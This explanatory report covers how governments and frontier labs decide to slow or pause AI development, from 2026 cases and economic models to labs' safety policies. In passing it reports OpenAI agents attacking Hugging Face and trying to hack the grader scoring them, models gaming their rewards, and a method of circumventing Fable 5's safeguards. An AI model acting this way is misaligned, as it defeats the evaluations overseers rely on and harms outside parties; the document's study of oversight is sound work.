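# How governments and frontier labs decide when to pace AI development, and what evidence they use

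## What pacing AI development means and who decides it

Pacing AI development means deliberately controlling how fast companies train, use and release more capable AI systems. It mainly concerns frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Two decisions in 2026 made pacing a practical question.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both for all customers to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

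On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (the fit between its behaviour and human intentions). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

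In June a government acted within about a day against a product already on sale, although the company objected. The November case was a company's own decision to hold back, made before the model existed.

### The activities a lab or a government can slow

A frontier model goes through several stages, and the drawbacks of a delay differ at each. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, from November 2024, reports Amodei's description of the process. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and other data, can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. Next is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good outputs. The lab then runs internal tests and arranges outside checks, often with safety groups in the US and the UK.

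A lab that slows pretraining loses ground to its competitors. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that the gap between US labs is usually a few months at most, and that their lead over Chinese labs seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The lab feels the effects late, though, because its existing products keep selling. Slowing pretraining also provides protection at the earliest possible point, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist. Anthropic is using its six-week pause to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that guard weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Neither the pause nor these measures make the models already in use any safer.

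RL training is the stage in which models learn to carry out long tasks, such as programming, by acting and having their work scored. Stopping at this stage delays the skills that customers pay for, but the lab keeps the pretrained model and can resume. It protects against models learning bad habits, above all attacking the scoring instead of doing the task, and against harm done during training when a model has tools and a network connection. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, points to an incident in summer 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated them. He wants outside evaluators to examine training processes as well as finished models.

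Internal deployment, a lab's use of a model for its own work, gets less public attention than release but may have more effect on the speed of development. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI). A lab that limits internal use gives up some of that speed but gains time to examine a new model before it helps build its successor. This provides some protection against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic has announced a small experiment of this kind, in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model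 for research on future capabilities.

Delaying a model's public release protects against misuse by outsiders, but it does little to stop the model from being stolen or misbehaving inside the lab, since the finished model is still there. The delay also costs the lab revenue immediately and deprives users, including people who defend computer networks, of the model's benefits. After release, a lab can switch off a model that it serves only from its own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

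A single decision may affect more than one of these activities, sometimes by accident. The June order covered foreign nationals among Anthropic's employees, so officials worried about outside access also restricted internal deployment.

### Pacing, pause, halt and restricted release

People use "pause", "halt", "restricted release" and "pacing" loosely, and some apparent disagreements are only about wording. A pause is a temporary stop to a named activity, such as one training run. A halt is a stop with no planned end, or one that ends only when somebody has shown that the work is safe. In a restricted release, only chosen users get the finished model. For example, CNA reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. Pacing is the wider practice, which can use any of these measures but doesn't have to stop work, as when a lab trains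 on schedule but spends two more months on testing.

Amodei makes much the same distinction. In his September essay, pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it; it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The same essay announced the pretraining delay, which a post on the forum LessWrong soon described as a pause. Both descriptions are fair, since he rejects a general stop to the field but postponed one activity at one company.

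Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives an older and broader definition that counts three things as slowing down dangerous AI: lowering the general speed of progress, as a fall in funding would; shifting people and money from riskier work to other work; and halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which for some systems might mean permanently. Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety projects fits the second category, though a list of pauses would omit it. Grace also argues that this kind of restraint is ordinary. Her examples include the US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which ran from the 1970s to the 2000s, and the moratorium that early recombinant DNA researchers organised among themselves. These examples show that societies do hold back valuable technologies, but not that the restraint was wise. The vaccine example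 suggests how much harm restraint can do, since strep A causes about 500,000 deaths a year.

### Who can decide

Inside a lab, the chief executive, who controls the launch schedule, usually makes the first decision. Who can overrule him depends on the company's governance structure, and Anthropic's is unusually complicated. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, drawing on the company's filing for its stock market listing, explains that an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board and can remove those directors, but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee had two members at the time of the filing in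 October 2026, the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official.

How much of a check this provides is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and he considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Public shareholders have one vote per share and are unlikely to be able to force a decision either way. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh the public interest against returns, which gives the board some legal discretion. The company has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for that reason.

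A government minister can act quickly where a statute already gives the power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department controls exports, did so in June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls his order the first major use of export control law directly against AI models rather than chips. Lutnick's letter withdrawing the order records Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

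Security agencies advise on threats and may need time to prepare their own defences. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that one administration official gave this need for time as a reason why any model at the level of Mythos should go through the government first. Regulators apply rules that legislators have written, but the US had few such federal laws in 2026. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process. Officials can also achieve a lot through requests. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after one such request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

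### The path of evidence

None of these people runs the tests, so they rely on what others report. Evidence normally leads to action in five steps: someone runs a test or notices an incident, someone writes down a finding, an adviser summarises it, a leader weighs it against all the other considerations, and the leader's judgement becomes an instruction for others to carry out.

A small case from February 2025 includes most of these steps. Members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing launches, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests. Under Anthropic's policy, the testers had to judge whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge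 make such weapons, or whether it offered only unreliable instructions no more detailed than a web search would turn up. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) gives this account secondhand, from a report by Bloomberg, which spoke to Amodei.

Information can drop out at every step. A test shows what a model did under the conditions tested. Testers who make little effort to draw out an ability will underrate it, and a report of one striking success doesn't tell readers how often the model succeeds. A finding is also hard to use without a comparison. In June the government acted in response to a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws without it. Whether the method added any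 danger depends on that comparison, which is the sort of detail a short summary leaves out.

The summary is probably the least reliable step when time is short. Axios reported that Amazon and at least five other companies telephoned senior officials over one evening and the following morning, and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence by the time of the order. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the response "way out of line" with its contents. Her judgment carries some weight because she read the report itself, but it is not conclusive, since officials may have held intelligence that they shared with neither her nor Anthropic.

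Leaders also judge the people who bring them evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself. If the source is right, officials were weighing the company's attitude along with the technical finding, and a better technical report might not have changed the outcome. Carrying out a decision can also change its effect, as when an order about foreign nationals ended up removing the models for everyone.

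The two cases differ most in the time between warning and decision. Anthropic's testers had nearly a week in 2025, long enough to find out that the first alarm was overstated. In June 2026, less than a day passed between Amazon's first call and the order.

One remedy is to have fewer people handle an assessment before it reaches the decision-maker. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, describes a proposed US bill under which the largest developers must hire a licensed outside verifier with access to their full operations and records. Every six months, the verifier would send its assessment to the developer and a senior Commerce official at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. Someone in the department would still have to summarise it for the department's head.

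### Earlier attempts

Labs held models back well before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but published only a much smaller version because it feared misuse such as mass-produced fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it tested the model, partly with outside experts, and did further work on the model's behaviour. About a week after the release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. More than 30,000 people signed. No major lab announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Amodei still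 thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk. In 2022 Grace had listed a similar argument, that safety work may be most useful just before the dangerous systems arrive, among the reasons people gave her for not slowing down. Her own first guess was that slowing some AI research was "probably" right even then.

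### What the evidence about these decisions can show

Most public knowledge of pacing decisions comes from case reports, meaning company statements, official letters and news stories. They are good for establishing who called whom, when, and what happened next. But nearly everyone who supplies them has a stake in the story, and many speak anonymously. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, so outsiders can't check that it moved. The article still concludes that something moved, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. It is sensible to grade such sources by what the speaker risks by being wrong.

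Written policies and laws establish what a lab has promised or what a minister may do, but it takes a case report to learn whether anyone followed them. Measurements such as METR's describe the models and the speed of progress, not how fast is too fast. Surveys and public statements record what leaders and experts are willing to say they believe, which may differ from what drives their decisions. Formal models derive results from assumptions, such as how much an extra month improves safety, and are only as good as those assumptions. The record of outside research can show that a study reached a leader, but whether it changed the decision is much harder to establish.

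Only experiments isolate the causes of officials' decisions. A researcher gives officials versions of the same case that differ in one respect, such as the format of a summary, and any systematic difference in their answers must come from that change. Most of these experiments concern other policy fields, and the officials risk nothing by answering, so it takes some guesswork to apply the results to a minister who has a few hours to respond to an alarming report.

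## Formal models of when slowing down is worth its cost

Amodei's case for an extra year or two of alignment work depends on how much safety each year adds and how much is lost by waiting. To model this trade-off formally, a modeller specifies who chooses, what they want and how the risk changes over time, then works out the best choice. Four papers account for most of this modelling for AI. They use the same Greek letters for different quantities, so a symbol defined for one paper does not carry over to the others.

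### Rivals and the temptation to skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

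The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team settles on

s = μ / (e·n), up to a maximum of 1.

The formula balances two effects of a small cut in a team's safety. The cut makes the team more likely to win, by an amount proportional to 1/μ, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. With more rivals those cases are rarer, so the team has less to lose by cutting safety, while the gain stays the same. When μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

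Information about capabilities increases the risk. With two teams and the same parameter values, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to stay in the race. The risk is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities. In that case the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a leader with a rival close behind takes large risks.

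Both results have exceptions. At e = 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities face a 42% risk, against 56% if each knows only its own. When skill matters far more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

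"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described real teams as close to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would work. Labs now publish benchmark scores, which brings the race nearer to the public-information case, in which teams know each other's capabilities, although labs know less about each other's unreleased models.

In the model, the race happens once and each team chooses only its level of safety. Teams learn nothing during the race and answer to no government. The model therefore explains why a careful lab with a small lead feels pressure to hurry, but it can't be used to work out how long a delay would be worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues suggest mergers between teams, more trust and agreements to move away from the equilibrium. They concede that secrecy, which often helps in the model, makes trust harder to build.

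### Growth against the risk of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones leaves rivals out and asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society runs an advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, and δ is the yearly risk that everyone dies. The best time to stop is when consumption reaches the level c* at which

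v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c).

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the gain in wellbeing from consuming slightly more. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep developing AI until v(c) rises to the ratio of growth to risk.

For the United States today, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, which is above v, and it makes sense to proceed for a while. With a 2% risk, g/δ is 5, which is below v, and the best choice is to stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the useful finding is how sharply the answer changes with the risk.

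How long to run the AI depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, the best choice is 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however rich people become.

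In a second model the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) / U(g_ai, m_ai),

where U is total welfare, given a growth rate g and a death rate m, without AI (₀) and with it (ai). Jones calculates these cutoffs:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
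|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion (γ) of 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than greater wealth. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the years gained can be compared directly with years of life lost. Concern for future generations can lower or raise the cutoff. When Jones gives the future more weight, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI lengthens them.

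Jones acknowledges that he omits spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower, so his calculations apply once nobody can reduce the risk further. He has since written a paper on how much to spend on reducing it, according to his slides (Jones 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*). Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to decisions about pausing. But in August 2025 he reported that his code had found only locally best answers, and that with corrected code a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

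### Holding back use while evidence arrives

Jones's society knows the size of the risk from the start. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, society finds out about it over time. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology of quality Q_O or switch to a new one of quality Q_N, which improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event the authors call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that use it can't switch back. A sector should adopt when

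αQ_N − Q_O > μλη · [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, which is the current belief that a disaster is coming (μ) times the yearly rate at which it would arrive (λ), the chance of being unable to switch back (η) and the size of the loss. The bracket gives that size by adding up, over all future years, the old technology's lost output and the damage δ in excess of the new technology's output. The discount rate is ρ, and the old and new technologies grow at rates g_O and g_N.

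Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability people assign to a disaster eventually happening, according to the rule dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ). In the model, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average (λ = 0.05 per year). μ then falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. With the further assumptions that half of the sectors get stuck and that a stuck sector suffers damage of one to five times its output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

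A better technology should spread more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's capability, and fast growth puts most of the benefits far in the future, where a short delay barely affects them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, a better technology should spread faster. A planner who reasons this way would also hold back if they thought harm was only 20% likely, whereas a law may require stronger evidence.

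The weakest assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They argue that many misuses become visible before use is widespread, but admit that early use might speed up learning, which would favour trials in a few sectors. The model also requires the discount rate to exceed the growth rate, so at their 4% discount rate it doesn't apply to the 10% growth that Jones considers. In the model, the new technology improves at the same pace however few sectors use it, so the paper is an argument for restricting release and has little bearing on slowing training.

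The model does give governments a reason to intervene. A firm that bears only part of the damage from a new technology will adopt it too early, and a tax equal to the expected damage the firm ignores would correct this. If the authorities can't set a separate tax for each sector, they can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low. However, in a model by the economist Joshua Gans, making firms liable after harm occurs works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability is poorly suited, though, to damage too large for any firm to pay for.

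### How long to wait before launching

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes delay itself the choice. He counts only the interests of people alive today. For them the cost of waiting is that some will die before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, can cure disease and ageing. He begins with a choice between launching now and never. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, a launch raises life expectancy when

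(1 − x)·1400 > 40,

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%.

If safety work can make the launch less dangerous, the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or zero if the expression in brackets is 1 or less. Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Roughly speaking, people should wait as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than their own chance of dying that year.

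If the risk today is 50% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives an immediate launch as the best choice, because waiting achieves too little. At 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years. At 50% it is about four years, and at 90% it is less than two, because most of the risk is soon removed. If the starting risk is 5% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is again to launch immediately. Bostrom finds longer waits when people dislike risking their lives, and shorter ones when policy gives priority to the old and the sick, who have the least time to wait.

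Jones would accept a risk of only a few per cent in some cases where Bostrom would accept almost any risk. Most of the gap comes from the 1,400-year lifespan, so anyone who doubts that figure has reason to doubt the 97% too. Counting only living people matters as much. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside a planned analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. A reply in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, apparently his, says he would not argue that his chosen stance is the correct one. In another copy of that discussion, a critic objected that this stance should obviously not be the basis for society's decisions. The reply was that governments use a narrower stance, since they care little about foreigners or the unborn.

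An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), includes the interests of humanity as a whole. In its model, the downside of waiting is the background risk of other catastrophes, so waiting is worthwhile as long as safety improves faster than that risk accumulates. If the background risk were one in a thousand a year, for example, it would be worth waiting for quite small improvements. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. He also worries that selfish actors would accept more risk, so spreading safety techniques might encourage some of them to launch.

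### What waiting can teach, and when it matters

A lab that waits can still launch next month, whereas a launch may be impossible to undo. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Part of it comes from information that arrives during the delay, but only if that information could change the decision. If a lab would release its model whatever the tests showed, a month of testing has no value for the release decision. The delay can still help if engineers use the month to fix something.

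Bostrom's model of safety testing illustrates this condition. The starting risk is unknown and could take any of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and a system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time. A single pass at the start would lower the estimated average risk to about 20%, and a single failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to set a date in advance. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. His model also assumes that the failure rate matches the true risk exactly, which no real test can guarantee. On the published account, Anthropic's delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 met the condition because the company's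 policy tied stronger measures to what the testers found.

Rivals complicate the picture, as an example with invented numbers shows. A lab has a model almost ready. If it proceeds, the risk of a catastrophe is p₀ = 5%. If it delays and still finishes first, the risk falls to p₁ = 3%. But a less careful rival may overtake it during the delay, with probability s, and then the risk is p_r = 8%. Delay lowers the risk only if

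(1 − s)·p₁ + s·p_r < p₀.

Delay leaves the risk unchanged at 5% when the chance of being overtaken, s, is (5 − 3)/(8 − 3), or 40%. If that chance is 20%, delay lowers the risk to 4.0%. If it is 50%, delay raises the risk to 5.5%, even though the lab itself is more careful.

Delay also loses sales and makes users wait for benefits. Suppose the lab considers these losses as bad as half a percentage point of risk. Delay is then worthwhile only if s is below 30%. If the losses are as bad as a full point, s must be below 20%, and the delay in the earlier example only breaks even.

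The same example shows the value of better information about rivals. Suppose the lab thinks s is equally likely to be 20% or 50%. Delay then carries an average risk of 4.75%, slightly below the 5% risk of proceeding. If the lab could first find out which value was right, it would delay at 20% (4.0% risk) and proceed at 50% (5% risk), which would lower the average risk by a quarter of a percentage point, to 4.5%. But if the two possible values were 10% and 35%, the lab would delay either way, so finding out would not lower the risk. Because the decision depends so much on s, leaders' beliefs about their rivals may matter more than any test of the AI model.

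Creating options also takes resources. The essay *Radical Optionality* describes the dilemma for governments, which risk designing rules badly if they act too early and may lose the chance to act if they wait too long. It recommends building the capacity to govern AI now. A government has little to gain from waiting for evidence if it can't inspect a lab.

### When to spend a limited delay

A lab with a lead of a few months can't delay for long, so it matters when in development it delays. Bostrom expects moderate progress on safety until artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with broadly human-level abilities) exists. Researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work, and he assumes that safety progress will surge for weeks or months, stay fairly fast for about a year, and then slow down. On these assumptions, the best pause often begins once the system exists and lasts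 from a few months to a few years. In many scenarios it is even worth hurrying through the earlier stage. The surge is plausible, but the advice to pause late follows almost directly from assuming it.

A late pause has its own dangers. Someone could steal the finished system, and Bostrom grants that near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous in the meantime, for instance by spreading the ability to make bioweapons. An early pause avoids both dangers and leaves time for preparations that nobody can rush. But Bostrom fears that people will think an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one.

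The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, doubts that anyone can time a single pause well. He thinks extra time matters most in a "critical window", when systems are advanced enough for preparation to be most productive but not yet seriously dangerous, and nobody will know exactly when that window opens. He therefore proposes continuous limits on the computing power that companies use for research and development, which regulators could tighten or loosen as evidence came in. The limits would include a hard cap, a progressive tax below it, and a separate cap on single training runs to prevent evasion. They cover research as a whole because final training runs use only about 10% of its computing power. Such a scheme would need a government, and probably several, whereas a lab can delay its own training run unilaterally.

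The main objection to a pause is that chips and training methods would keep improving during it, so companies could train much more powerful models for the same money once it ended. Specialists call this build-up an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, because a sudden jump might be more dangerous than steady progress and society would have had no practice with the models in between. felipecalerof makes the same objection to the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter. He thinks progress would not fully catch up with where it would otherwise have been, but if the faster progress came when preparation mattered most, there would be less time to prepare.

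He replies that the limits should last through the critical window and rise gradually, so that capabilities advance slowly and reduce some of the build-up. Limits on research computing also slow the search for better methods, though not the improvement of chips. This only partly answers the objection, because every year of restraint makes it cheaper for someone else to reach the forbidden level and more tempting to cheat. The size of the rebound is an empirical question, and his curves only illustrate the argument. The build-up from a six-week delay at one company can't be large, since the lab misses only six weeks of progress and its rivals keep using new chips and methods as they appear. The objection is strongest against a long pause across the whole industry.

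## What the labs' written policies say about stopping

The formal models depend on an estimate of the risk of going ahead, and a lab close to a launch has reason to underestimate it. Frontier labs try to guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them hold a model back. The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

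A typical policy names a few dangerous abilities, sets a capability threshold for each, and describes the safeguards a company needs once a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three early policies, found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards fell short. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that legislators now use these documents as a reference, so the wording also has consequences outside the companies.

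| Lab | Latest published text | What it covers | How it grades a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Capability thresholds, each paired with an argument for safety that a developer should be able to make |
| OpenAI | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" capability |
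| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Severe risks from high-impact capabilities, including misalignment and automated AI research | Critical Capability Levels |
| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | Chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, loss of control | Specific catastrophic outcomes in each area |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | Openness to abuse, tendencies such as deceiving users, dual-use abilities such as hacking | Tests of individual behaviours |

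OpenAI's text is the oldest of the five. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that partly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Version 2 still appears to be the published text, so readers have to gather OpenAI's newer rules from its blog posts.

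### From test to decision at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models every three to six months. The report also covers any internal model that poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The company's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then look for gaps, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may train or deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then receive the report, the internal criticism and the decision.

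The order changes if the company relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its own models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. This gives the trust a veto over some of the chief executive's most important decisions. But the policy leaves questions of interpretation, such as whether the argument played a major role, to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

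Reports do not have to coincide with launches. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of it. If it concludes that an internal model poses much greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis, so employees may be using the model for weeks before outsiders read about it. Version 3.4 has no waiting period before internal use, and the 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November is a later experiment.

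Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review, and it approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and trust consider a report, but it has not yet promised this.

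A model is "highly capable" at automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. A model also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, so that two years' progress takes one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, the combined yearly gain is ninefold, and doubled progress would be a gain of 81-fold.

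In July the company clarified that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic isn't directly comparable with the threshold, because it concerned well-specified tasks. The policy concerns capabilities as a whole, and compares the pace with the fastest that the company has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Careful people could disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's firmest promises to delay apply only to models that have.

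### The path to a decision at the other labs

A model that reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, so a Critical rating can hold up training. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra.

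OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders, who make the decisions, and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the leaders, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on LessWrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research in a sealed-off environment, use by employees, and release, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI says its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear which ones must be.

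OpenAI also has a much faster rule for stopping a single activity. It aims to have its monitoring system raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem, such as an attempt to steal data or get around safeguards. If the alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, safety, security and research staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rule covers RL training and tests in which the company's stronger models use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

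Under this rule, the activity stops unless somebody can show that it is harmless, and staff can stop it without waiting for the chief executive. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover questions that take longer to answer, such as whether a model is safe enough to keep in use for months. A lab needs both kinds of rule because an agent that is breaking into another company's computers has to be stopped before the next quarterly report, and managers need more than an alarm to decide whether to start the next training run.

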